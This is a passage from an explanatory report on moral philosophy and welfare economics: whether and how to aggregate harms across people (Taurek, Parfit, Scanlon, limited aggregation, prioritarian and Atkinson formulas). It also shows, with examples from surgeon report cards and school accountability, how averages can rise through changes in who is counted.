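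Parfit's arguments about permissions and suffering are much stronger than Taurek's. Parfit's slogan is less conclusive, because a coin toss also treats all six people alike. He needs the further assumption that each extra person strengthens the case for saving their group. An impartial observer with an equal chance of being any of the six would want to save the five, since that gives a five-in-six chance of survival and a coin toss gives only one in two. But Taurek would deny that the observer's odds matter to David, who has no chance if the rescuer saves the five.

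*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) takes a position in between. Perhaps five deaths aren't a greater loss to anyone, but four more people are losing their lives, and that should count for something. Scanlon tries to get this result without adding up the losses. David's complaint balances the complaint of one of the five. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, each of the other four can complain that the rescuer is deciding as though they weren't there. This relies on something like the responsiveness condition in May's theorem, that an extra supporter should break a tie. Taurek could reply that the options were never tied in that sense, just as someone torn between two careers usually stays torn when one of them offers another £100 a year.

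Parfit also suspected that people who refuse to add up small harms are often just concerned about the worst off. Suppose we could save either one person with arthritis from going blind or any number of blind people from getting arthritis. The one faces a much greater harm, but without help the blind people would also end up with both conditions, so many of us would hesitate to put the one first. In another of Parfit's cases, many people were in agony yesterday and would have minor pain today, while one person had minor pain yesterday and would be in agony today. Each person we don't help will have had a day of agony and a day of minor pain, so the one has no special claim to be helped as the worst off over the two days. A survey of today's pain wouldn't show this, however carefully an analyst combined the answers.

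### The case for adding up small harms

In a 1997 paper about headaches and human lives, Alastair Norcross argued that enough headaches can be worse than a death. His argument starts with one death. It seems that some number of people becoming paralysed would be worse, and some larger number losing a limb would be worse still. The series continues through harms that are each only slightly less serious than the last but affect many more people, until the harm is a headache. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the headaches at the end are worse than the death at the beginning.

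A critic can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting one of the steps or transitivity. Rejecting a step means accepting that no number of people suffering one harm could be worse than one person suffering a very slightly greater harm. That is hard to believe about any particular step, but most people also find the conclusion hard to believe.

Norcross also pointed out that ordinary policy already trades lives for convenience. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour across the United States would save many lives a year, and its main drawback would be longer journeys, yet few people think the government has to impose one. Similarly, people drive to the pharmacy for headache pills. If each trip carries a one-in-ten-million risk of a fatal crash, ten million trips prevent ten million headaches and cause about one death.

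Critics can reply that each driver accepts a tiny risk for their own benefit, so the trip is a good bet for each of them, whereas Jones is already receiving the shocks. This difference is real, but the reply doesn't cover pedestrians, who bear some of the risk of faster traffic and get little from it. The reply also raises a problem for Scanlon's test. If we judge complaints before anyone knows who will be hurt, Jones may have had no complaint on the morning he took the job. If we judge them afterwards, somebody killed by a car has an overwhelming complaint against a slightly higher speed limit.

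Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, separates two claims within the appeal to separate persons. The first is that harms to different people don't add up to a worse outcome, which he considers untenable. The second is that even if they do, we shouldn't always act to prevent the worse outcome. He thinks this relies on moral distinctions that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, already reject. It does, but that won't worry anyone who isn't a consequentialist. Parfit suggested something similar to the second claim in 1978, writing that the urgency of people's claims may not match the badness of outcomes. On that view, a total could correctly measure how bad an outcome is and still be a poor guide to whom to help.

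### Counting only relevant claims

Mann (2026) notes in *The Relevance View* that many of us let weaker claims add up to outweigh a stronger one in some cases but not in others. *Limited aggregation* is an attempt to turn this pattern into a rule. The most influential version is Aggregate Relevant Claims, from Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. Under this rule, we add up the relevant claims for each option, weighted by strength, and choose the option with the highest sum.

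In a simple numerical version, the strength of a person's claim is the number of points they stand to gain or lose, and a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. Under policy B, the fifth person loses 5 points and the other four gain 2 each. Each of the four claims is 40% as strong as the fifth person's, so they count, and B is chosen because the gains total 8 points against a loss of 5. If a policy instead took 5 points from one person and gave a million people 1 point each, each of the million claims would be only 20% as strong as that person's. None of them would count, so the policy would be rejected even though it would raise the total by 999,995 points.

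Voorhoeve counts a person's smaller claim as relevant if that person could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's larger one. People may use their own resources to prevent their own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but not to prevent a headache, so paraplegia is relevant to death and a headache isn't. Parfit objected that Taurek used this kind of permission to decide whom a bystander may save. The objection doesn't apply to Voorhoeve, who uses the permission only to decide whose claims the bystander should count.

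There is some evidence that people share these judgments. In an online survey that Voorhoeve cites, 63.9% of 532 respondents thought enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one life but no number of headaches could. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and philosophers who had chosen to take part. *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve 2018) reviews a study of 827 members of the general public. Their answers imply that about a fifth would let paraplegia, but not paralysis of a foot, outweigh ten cases of quadriplegia. Paralysis of a foot is a serious harm, so this share would probably have been higher if the study had used headaches instead.

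In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans. The public was outraged that the ranking put capping teeth above treating appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that health systems everywhere treat minor ailments with money that could save lives, and hardly anyone protests. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes turn into serious ones, as when a cold leads to a lung infection. People may also be willing to pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, in which case treating them needn't take money from anyone else. Both replies are plausible for some treatments, but they don't justify everything that health systems pay for.

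### A cycle without disagreement

Limited aggregation can produce a cycle even when everyone agrees on how large each harm is. Suppose we keep the rule that a claim counts if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim, and we can do only one of the following.

| Option | People we would help | Loss prevented for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 8 points | 8 |
| Y | 4 | 3 points | 12 |
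| Z | 20 | 1 point | 20 |

Y beats X by 12 points to 8, because a claim to 3 points is relevant to a claim to 8. Z beats Y by 20 to 12, because a claim to 1 point is relevant to a claim to 3. But a claim to 1 point is not relevant to a claim to 8, so X beats Z. No score can reproduce these results, because if Y scores higher than X and Z scores higher than Y, then Z scores higher than X.

If all three options are available, the rule ignores Z because of the strong claim behind X, and chooses Y. If X isn't available, it chooses Z. So whether we can help the one person determines which of the other groups we help, even though we don't help that person in either case. Similarly, a candidate who can't win can change the result under the Borda count.

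Voorhoeve thinks this is reasonable and compares it to keeping a promise. Suppose you would rather live alone than give your spare room to an asylum seeker, and you are entitled to. Then a friend whom you once promised a place to stay asks for it. You may not break the promise just to protect your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker, so you now take in the asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what you should do even though the friend doesn't get the room, so an option nobody chooses can matter. But a promise is a special commitment to one person, and it is less obvious why a stranger's claim should work the same way.

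### Horton's objection

Horton (2018) argued in *Always Aggregate* that limited aggregation also fails when a group contains people facing different harms. Hart (2024) restates the problem with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. In the version below, death has a strength of 8, paraplegia 4, losing a limb 2 and losing a finger 1. The threshold for relevance is still a quarter.

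| Ward | Patients | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 facing death | 8 |
| B | 5 facing the loss of a limb | 10 |
| C | 100 facing paraplegia | 400 |
| D | 1,000 facing the loss of a finger | 1,000 |

Suppose the hospital can help only A or D. It should choose A, because finger injuries are too minor to weigh against a death. Now suppose the patients from C join A, and the patients from B join D. The case for helping A's side should be stronger, because it has gained more people than D's side has, and their injuries are worse. But on some versions of limited aggregation, the five limb injuries cancel out the death. The finger injuries then count again and outweigh the paraplegia, so the hospital should help D's side instead.

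Other versions avoid this by staying with A and C, but it is odd that these wards should win together when each loses on its own. B beats A by 10 to 8, and D beats C by 1,000 to 400. Horton illustrates this with two pairs of buttons, one for A and B and one for C and D. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should press B and then D. If they are slightly longer, you may press A and C together, though it seems absurd that the length of your arms should decide who lives.

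Hart agrees that the first problem would be fatal, but argues that limited aggregation can avoid it by comparing each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. This sets the limbs against the paraplegia, which leaves nothing to cancel out the death. He accepts that every version has the second problem. A beats D and C beats B, so the wards that lose in one pairing win in the other. But he thinks this does no harm, because claims can affect one another, just as a football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a side that plays well together.

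Hart says the answer depends on whether pressing one button restricts the other choice. If the pairs are independent, you should treat them separately and save B and D. If pressing B disables C, and pressing D disables A, you should treat them as one decision and save A and C. This answer no longer involves the arms, but it is almost as strange, because you can save A and C together in both cases. Independent buttons only add the options of saving A and D or saving B and C. You wouldn't choose either, yet the patient in A dies because those options are available.

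Bastian Steuwer has proposed another version of limited aggregation, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, which aims to respect everyone who has a claim, including those we fail to save. Hart thinks it still has a form of the first problem. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, raised a further objection using cases that involve risk. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, showed that the same difficulty arises without risk, and traced it to principles about how a series of choices should fit together. Wu argued that those principles are doubtful anyway, because they conflict with ordinary judgments about when people may put themselves first.

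Kacper Kowalczyk's *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* (2024) turns the cycle into a practical problem. Three ships, with one, 1,000 and 1,000,000 passengers, follow each other round three islands and are about to break down at a random point. A rescuer can reach the nearest ship or the next one, but not the third. The harms get smaller as the numbers get larger, as they do from X to Y to Z, so whichever ship is nearest, limited aggregation favours the next one. Each passenger has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether the rescuer stops at the nearest ship or sails on, but sailing on adds a stressful delay. Before the breakdown, every passenger would therefore prefer a rescuer who stopped at the nearest ship. The objection is serious because it doesn't rely on adding people's interests together.

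Wu, who had defended limited aggregation against Horton, rejects it in a later draft, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*. In Wu's example, a googol people (1 followed by 100 zeros) each wait a few extra minutes for a show because the stage manager was chatting. If this is a moral catastrophe, our intuitions about small harms are so bad that we shouldn't trust them about Jones either. If it hardly matters, then small harms don't add up even when nothing stronger competes with them. Wu takes the second view and concludes that harms to different people never add up. A defender of limited aggregation could reply that the delay is a very bad outcome but gives no individual much of a claim. This answers the second half of the argument better than the first, which challenges our intuitions about Jones.

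### Fixing the weights in advance

An agency could produce a single score under limited aggregation by deciding in advance which burdens count. Voorhoeve describes a 2006 proposal by a Dutch advisory council that came close to this. The council measured the yearly burden of an illness on a scale from 0 (no health problem) to 1 (death). The public system would pay nothing for conditions below 0.1, such as a fungal infection of the toenails. Above that, it would pay up to €80,000 times the burden for each healthy year gained.

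Under the proposal, giving a twenty-year-old another 60 years of life would justify spending 60 × €80,000, or €4.8 million. Paraplegia has a burden of 0.3, so preventing a 60-year case gains the equivalent of 18 healthy years at up to €24,000 each, or €432,000. Preventing twelve such cases would justify €5.18 million, and twelve is the smallest number that would take priority over saving the one life. No number of toenail infections would take priority over it. The government rejected the proposal at first, but in 2012 a new coalition agreed to stop covering conditions with a low burden.

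This score can't produce a cycle, because each condition has the same weight whatever it is compared with. But the Dutch rule always ignores small claims, whereas limited aggregation ignores them only when somebody else has a much larger one. Under the Dutch rule, a million people with a burden of 0.09 each would count for less than one person with a burden of 0.1, even though the individual burdens are nearly equal.

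## Can a different formula repair the average?

A different formula can rank policy A above policy B, but someone has to decide how much extra weight to give the worst off. The table applies five formulas to the running example, in which A puts all five people at 6, and B puts four at 8 and the fifth at 1. Each figure is the level of wellbeing that, if all five people had it, would score the same as the policy under that formula.

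| Formula | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6.60 | B |
| Square-root mean | 6 | 6.07 | B |
| Rank-weighted mean | 6 | 5.67 | A |
| Geometric mean | 6 | 5.28 | A |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 6 | 1 | A |

The square-root formula averages the square roots of the scores and then squares the result. For B, the square roots average (4 × 2.828 + 1) / 5, or 2.463, which squares to 6.07. The rank-weighted mean counts the lowest score five times, the next lowest four times, and so on down to once for the highest, then divides the total by 15. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, so it ranks options in the same order as the product. Economists call this product *Nash welfare* after the mathematician John Nash, who used such a product in a 1950 theory of bargaining.

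### Giving priority to the worse off

Suppose one of the people at 8 under B could give two points to the fifth person, so that the scores became 8, 8, 8, 6 and 3. The mean would still be 6.6. Under the *Pigou–Dalton condition*, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, this transfer is an improvement, as is any transfer of wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one if nothing is lost, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. The mean doesn't satisfy this condition, but the square-root, rank-weighted and geometric formulas do, provided every score is above zero.

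The best-known reason for accepting the condition comes from Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. On what he called the Priority View, now known as prioritarianism, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to the fifth person matters more because that person is at 1, and it would matter just as much if nobody else were at 8.

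A prioritarian ranks options by *g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)*, where *g* always rises but gets steadily flatter, as the square root and the logarithm do. (Averaging logarithms gives the same ranking as the geometric mean.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) reports that, among rules that treat everyone alike and count every gain, only prioritarian ones satisfy Pigou–Dalton along with two other conditions: tiny changes in wellbeing shouldn't overturn a ranking, and people whom a choice doesn't affect shouldn't influence the ranking.

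Rank-weighting violates the second of these. Suppose a policy raises one person from 50 to 54 and lowers another from 100 to 90. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, this is an improvement if a third person is at 70. It makes things worse if the third person is at 10, because the person who gains is then second from the bottom and has a weight of 2 instead of 3. The policy doesn't affect the third person in either case. If the ranking includes people who have died, whether a policy is an improvement could depend on how well off someone was in ancient Egypt.

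### How much priority?

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of formulas in 1970 that covers most of the table. His index measures how much of the average is wasted, in effect, by an unequal distribution. He designed it for incomes, but it can take wellbeing scores too. If *μ* is the mean and *ε* (epsilon) is a number of 0 or more that represents aversion to inequality, the index is

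*I = 1 − (1/μ) × [(u₁^(1−ε) + … + uₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))*.

The part after the multiplication sign is the equivalent level shown in the table. It is the mean at *ε* = 0 and the square-root mean at *ε* = 0.5. The formula is undefined at *ε* = 1, so the geometric mean is used there instead. As *ε* grows without limit, the equivalent level approaches the lowest score.

For B, the index is about 0.08 (1 − 6.07/6.6) at an aversion of 0.5 and 0.20 (1 − 5.28/6.6) at an aversion of 1. For A, it is 0 at every level of aversion. An index of 0.20 means that, by this standard, the five people would be no worse off as a group if their average wellbeing were 20% lower but equally shared.

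The choice between A and B switches at an aversion of about 0.55. A small gain to someone at 1 counts about 2.8 times as much as the same gain to someone at 8 when aversion is 0.5, and about 3.1 times as much when it is 0.55. Few people have moral views precise enough to distinguish between these weights, and learning more about the five lives would not help.

Parfit said that prioritarians must use their judgement about how much priority to give the worse off. In his main example, taken from Nagel, a parent of two can move to a city, where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child's wellbeing would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's would be 10 and 9. Parfit used this case to introduce the idea of priority, but the square-root and geometric means both still favour the suburb. The city scores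 higher only once the aversion reaches nearly 2. Parfit warned that his figures weren't meant to be precise, but an agency that adopts a formula has to give it precise figures.

Checking just one or two values of *ε* can also mislead. In *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion*, Creedy (2019) considers eight people with incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. Raising the third income from 20 to 25 reduces measured inequality if *ε* is below 3.9, but increases it if *ε* is higher, because the two poorest people fall further behind the average. Creedy recommends testing a range of values before calling a tax reform progressive.

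### The zero point

Adding the same number to everyone's score never changes how the mean, the rank-weighted mean or maximin ranks two options, but it can change how the square-root and geometric means rank them. If we add 4 to every score, A becomes 10 for everyone, and B becomes 12 for four people and 5 for the fifth. B's geometric mean is now 10.07, so B beats A. An analyst who uses the geometric mean therefore needs to know what level of wellbeing should count as zero, and a survey doesn't establish that by labelling its lowest answer "0".

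Zeros also cause problems when they are genuine. Four people at 10 and one at 0 have a product of 0, the same as five people at 0, so Nash welfare ranks the two groups equally. Health economists even give negative values to health states they consider worse than death, and negative numbers have no logarithm.

Nash welfare does solve part of the problem of comparing people's scales. Earlier in the report, doubling the fifth person's scores reversed the order of the two policies' totals. The same change doubles both policies' products, so their order under Nash welfare stays the same. Each person's zero still has to be meaningful, but a point no longer has to be the same size for everyone.

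The square-root and other prioritarian formulas don't have this advantage, and they are also hard to interpret. Averaging square roots gives the same ranking whether the square root gives extra moral weight to the worse off or corrects a scale whose lower steps are larger than its upper ones. For this reason, Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is distinct from adding up wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we should settle how to measure wellbeing before deciding how to weight it. That is sound advice, but we can't follow it exactly because the evidence on how people space their answers isn't precise enough.

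### Attending only to the worst off

Maximin takes *ε* to its limit, counting only the worst off, which removes the need to choose a value. Rawls defended a version of it for the basic institutions of a society. He thought that people choosing those institutions without knowing their own place, or even the odds of ending up in each place, should make sure the worst place is tolerable. On these grounds he objected to the gamble that Harsanyi's impartial observer takes.

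Maximin is hard to accept as a rule for everyday policy. It would reject a change that lowered one person from 6 to 5.9 and raised a million people from 6.1 to 10. It also gives no weight to changes above the bottom. Leximin corrects this by breaking ties, but it has the same extreme priorities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, everyone in a group has a serious chronic illness, and one of them, Darsh, also gets headaches. Leximin would use the only available pill to stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse rather than to cure everyone else's illness, however many people that was.

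One compromise is rank-weighting, which the philosopher Lara Buchak supports by arguing that someone who might turn out to be anybody can reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight without considering only the worst one. Another compromise gives absolute priority only to people below some threshold, such as having their basic needs met. The problem then remains at the threshold, where a tiny loss to one person just below it outweighs large gains to any number of people just above it.

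### Levelling down

Suppose a disaster brings the other four people under B down to 1. The Atkinson index falls to 0, so an official whose target was to reduce the index would have fully succeeded. A target based on the equivalent level avoids this absurd result, because that level falls from 5.28 to 1.

Parfit's *Levelling Down Objection* is not easy to avoid. Someone who believes that inequality is bad in itself must accept that a disaster that brings the better off down to everyone else's level makes things better *in one way*, even if it makes them worse overall and is better for nobody. In Parfit's most vivid case, sighted people's eyes are removed without being given to the blind. Parfit (2012) pointed out that we can reject a theory because it gives implausible reasons, so it isn't enough to reply that equality is only one value among several and that blinding people is always worse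 on balance.

Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. He thinks it gets its force from the principle that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody, and he rejects that principle. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now whose life would be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would be happy. Waiting seems better, although it doesn't benefit the first child, who would never exist. This is a good argument against the principle, but the objection can survive without it. Compare four people with wellbeing levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5 with four at 3, 7, 10 and 15. The first group is more equal, but it is odd to say it has an advantage in distributive justice when its worst-off members are so much worse off.

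Prioritarians avoid the objection, since they care about how badly off people are rather than the gaps between them. But you can't tell from the score which view its user holds. For example, B's square-root figure of 6.07 is its mean of 6.6 minus 0.53, and an egalitarian can treat the 0.53 as a penalty for inequality.

### Prospects or final outcomes?

Any formula that gives extra weight to the worse off needs a rule for handling risk. Suppose again that the five people draw lots for who ends up at 1 under B, and that each cares only about their expected score of 6.6. A planner who applies the geometric mean to these expected scores gets 6.6 for the draw and 6 for A, and so chooses the draw. A planner who applies it to the final scores gets 5.28 for the draw, whoever loses, and so chooses A, which gives all five a lower expected score. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that every ranking that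 satisfies Pigou–Dalton must sometimes either go against everyone's expected interests or favour an option that will certainly turn out worse by the ranking's own standard.

The first planner, using the same formula, would also switch to A as soon as someone draws the losing lot, because the expectations then become 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that applying priority to people's expectations can lead to a series of choices that lowers everyone's expectations, which this approach was supposed to prevent.

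Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend the second planner. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them a medicine. One medicine would leave both with impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). The other would leave one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with very poor sight (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. Each child's expected utility from the second medicine is 0.825, so either child's guardian would choose it.

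But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew Bill would end up at 0.65, she would rightly choose the equal medicine for his sake, and that she would do the same for Adam. She therefore knows that she would choose the equal medicine whichever child she learned would lose, so it seems irrational to choose anything else now. The guardians agree on the gamble only because neither knows which child will lose.

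The argument doesn't apply to a gamble that affects one child alone, because full information would then sometimes favour the gamble. It also requires a strong priority for the worse off. The geometric mean ranks the unequal result slightly higher, since 1 × 0.65 is more than 0.8 × 0.8. If having had a fair chance matters in itself, Teresa should count it as part of each result, which might make the gamble the better choice.

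Breast cancer screening raises the same question. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped some of the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise end up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one patient should follow that patient's expected interests, but they think public officials should also consider how the final outcomes are distributed.

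Michael Otsuka and Voorhoeve raise a related objection to prioritarianism. Suppose one person will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances. One treatment would leave her wellbeing at 4 or 7, and another at 2 or 10. The second gives her higher expected wellbeing (6 against 5.5), but averaging square roots favours the first. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this treats a risk to one person as if it were a conflict between two people. It therefore neglects the separateness of persons, as critics say the average does when it treats many people like one. A prioritarian can reply that the extra weight applies only when different people's interests conflict, but the formula then needs a separate rule for cases without such a conflict.

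### Swapping places

Every formula in the table satisfies *anonymity*, meaning that the score stays the same if people swap places. This protects against favouritism, but it also means the score can't show who gained and who lost. If a new policy moved the first person in B from 8 to 1 and the fifth from 1 to 8, none of B's scores would change, although the first person would have lost seven points.

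The scores would also be the same whether the fifth person was at 1 because of an illness, a dangerous job they had volunteered for, or a fraud committed by the other four. These cases call for different responses, but a list of wellbeing levels doesn't show who harmed whom or whether anyone consented. Nozick similarly objected to judging distributions by their pattern, because he thought justice depends on people's histories and entitlements. Parfit set this objection aside by considering only cases where nobody has any special claim, but governments usually can't limit themselves to such cases.

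Anonymous scores can also fail to show persistent disadvantage. If the five people take turns at the bottom under B, each averages 6.6 over five years. If the fifth person is always at the bottom, that person averages 1. A score calculated separately each year is the same in both cases. Scoring whole lives would fix this, but would still leave out the facts about harm and consent. Giving named people different weights would be worse, since officials could favour their friends. It makes more sense to treat rights and consent as separate tests that a policy has to pass, whatever its score.

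### Publishing more than the mean

An agency can also keep the mean and publish other figures beside it. Suppose the first three of the five people live in the north and the other two in the south.

| Published figure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6.6 |
| Share scoring 4 or less | 0% | 20% |
| Mean of the lowest fifth | 6 | 1 |
| Mean in the north | 6 | 8 |
| Mean in the south | 6 | 4.5 |

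If the fifth person fell from 1 to 0, the share scoring 4 or less would stay at 20%, but the mean of the lowest fifth would fall to 0. In a large population, the mean of the lowest tenth works the same way, and it is less sensitive than maximin to one unusual survey answer. It doesn't reflect changes among people above the lowest tenth, which is harmless if the overall mean is printed next to it.

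Reporting the full distribution takes only eleven percentages on a scale from 0 to 10, and these contain everything that an anonymous formula uses. Readers can then apply whatever aversion to inequality they think is right. But the distribution doesn't rank the options, so somebody still has to choose.

Only the subgroup figures in the table can change when two people swap scores. If the third and fifth people swapped, the mean in the north would fall to 5.67 and the mean in the south would rise to 8. But a swap between the fourth and fifth people, who both live in the south, wouldn't change either mean. The differences that subgroup figures can show therefore depend on which groups an agency chooses. The smallest groups, which may be the worst off, often have too few respondents for a reliable figure.

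The United Nations Development Programme already publishes several figures together. Its latest table (UNDP, 2025) gives Iceland 0.972 and Norway 0.970 on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Adjusting for inequality using Atkinson's formula, with inequality aversion set to 1, lowers the scores to 0.923 and 0.909 and widens the gap from 0.002 to 0.014. The table also reports that the poorest 40% of Icelanders receive 23.9% of the country's income and the richest tenth receive 22.0%.

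However, the diagram in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) shows each of the three components being adjusted separately before they are combined. The result would therefore be the same whether one group had the shortest lives, the lowest incomes and the least education, or three different groups had one of these disadvantages each. To tell these cases apart, analysts need data that link all three components for the same person.

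## How can an average rise when nobody is better off?

An average can rise when nobody is better off if the set of people in it changes. Suppose ten people use a service, eight with a wellbeing score of 8 and two with a score of 3, so the mean is 7.0. If the two unhappy users leave, the mean rises to 8.0, although the other eight still score 8. The new mean would be the same whether the two who left found something better or became worse off.

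Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't stop a population score from rising when nobody is better off, and can make the rise larger. If the fifth person under policy B were no longer counted, the mean would rise from 6.6 to 8, and the lowest score would rise from 1 to 8.

### Changes in the mix

A change in the mix of people can even hide a loss to everybody. Suppose a service has 50 premium members who score 8 and 50 basic members who score 4. Over a year, everyone who stays loses half a point, 30 basic members leave, and 30 new people join the premium plan.

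| | Premium | Basic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 50 at 8 | 50 at 4 | 6.0 |
| End of year | 80 at 7.5 | 20 at 3.5 | 6.7 |
| End-of-year scores with the original mix | 50 at 7.5 | 50 at 3.5 | 5.5 |

The overall mean rises by 0.7 even though the mean of each group falls. The last row shows that lower scores reduce the overall mean by 0.5, while the new mix of groups raises it by 1.2.

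This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when an analyst combines the groups. It is easy to confuse with the *Will Rogers effect*, in which moving people between groups raises the average of both. Rogers, an American comedian, supposedly joked that migrants who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. If one group has scores of 8, 8 and 5 and another has 4 and 2, their means are 7 and 3. Moving the person who scored 5 to the second group raises the means to 8 and about 3.7, though nobody's score has changed and the mean of all five scores is still 5.4.

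Alvan Feinstein and colleagues reported in 1985 that better scans had revealed small tumours doctors used to miss, leading doctors to reclassify some early-stage patients as late-stage. These patients were sicker than those who stayed in the early-stage group but healthier than those already in the late-stage group, so survival improved in both groups even if nobody lived longer.

Publishing a breakdown by group helps guard against Simpson's paradox, which misleads people who look only at the overall figure. But the Will Rogers effect misleads people who look only at the groups, so the breakdown is a good precaution only if the groups keep the same members or the overall figure appears beside them.

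### Report cards for heart surgeons

These effects are more worrying when someone's reputation depends on an average and they can influence who is in it. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and it later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient often knows things the official data leave out, so surgeons could improve their published rates by choosing healthier patients.

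*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened, using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. The study covered about 970,000 people who had a bypass and about 1.77 million who entered hospital with a heart attack. Most bypasses are planned, so surgeons have some choice over who gets one, but not over who has a heart attack. For each group, the researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states.

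| Estimated effect of the report cards | Bypass patients | Heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness beforehand, measured by the previous year's hospital spending | Down 4–5% | No decline |
| Deaths within a year | Down about 1 percentage point | Up about 0.45 points, with weak statistical support |
| Readmission for heart failure within a year | Up 0.1–0.3 points | Up about 0.5 points |

Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths among bypass patients to the change in who had surgery. Earlier studies of New York, which looked only at deaths among these patients, had concluded that the report cards worked. One estimated that deaths within 30 days had fallen by 0.7 percentage points, and Dranove and colleagues found a similar improvement.

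The mix seems to have changed mainly because surgeons operated on more of the healthier patients. Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of about 13%, and the whole increase was among those who hadn't been in hospital the year before. In the main estimates, sicker patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before, but they were about one percentage point less likely when compared only with patients in nearby states. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points. In a separate survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

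The study covers at most the first four years, and only two states published these report cards, so other changes in those states could explain part of the difference. Still, the contrast between the two columns is hard to explain without a change in who had surgery. More of the sickest heart attack patients also went to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit.

### Schools and the pass mark

A pass rate is also an average, in which each pupil counts as 1 or 0. If the pass mark is 50, raising a pupil's score from 48 to 51 improves the pass rate, but raising it from 20 to 45 doesn't. A school can therefore improve its rate without helping its weakest pupils. The No Child Left Behind Act, an American law that took effect in 2002, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who met a proficiency standard.

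In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago, where the school district had introduced a similar system in 1996. To assess the 2002 law, they compared fifth-graders tested that year with fifth-graders tested in 2001 who had similar third-grade scores. Under both systems, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest, as one would expect if teachers concentrated on pupils near the pass mark.

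Other studies don't show the same pattern. States phased the law in, so a grade's results might count towards a school's rating one year but not the year before. In *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, Ballou and Springer (2017) used data from 2002–03 to 2005–06 to compare maths scores in each grade before and after this change. In general, they found no evidence that pupils near the standard gained at the expense of those far below it, though there were inconsistent signs that the strongest pupils did worse as a result. *Status vs. Growth*, which follows North Carolina pupils over ten years, reports little or no evidence that schools ignored those far below the standard.

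The difficulty of the standard may explain some of the disagreement. Lauen and Gaddis (2016), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, also studied North Carolina, which raised its maths standard in 2006 and its reading standard in 2008. The gap between low achievers and pupils near grade level then widened. A harder standard puts a pass out of reach for more pupils that year, so schools have less reason to spend time on them. So a pass mark can lead schools to neglect their weakest pupils, but it doesn't always.

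### Who should exist?

Hospitals and schools deal with people who already exist, but some policies also affect who will be born. If *n* people have a mean wellbeing of *m*, adding someone at *u* changes the mean by

*(u − m) / (n + 1)*.

A new person therefore raises the average only if their wellbeing is above it. Under policy A, where everyone is at 6, a child who would be at 5.9 would lower the average, even if the child would be glad to be alive and nobody else would be affected. If the aim is to maximise average wellbeing, it is better not to have the child.

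By the same arithmetic, it seems better to get rid of existing people who are below the average. Doing so repeatedly would leave only the best-off. A defender of averaging can reply that the average should cover the whole lives of everyone who ever lives. Killing someone then usually lowers the average, because it shortens their life but they still count. This is a good reply about killing, but it doesn't solve the problem of the child who would be at 5.9.

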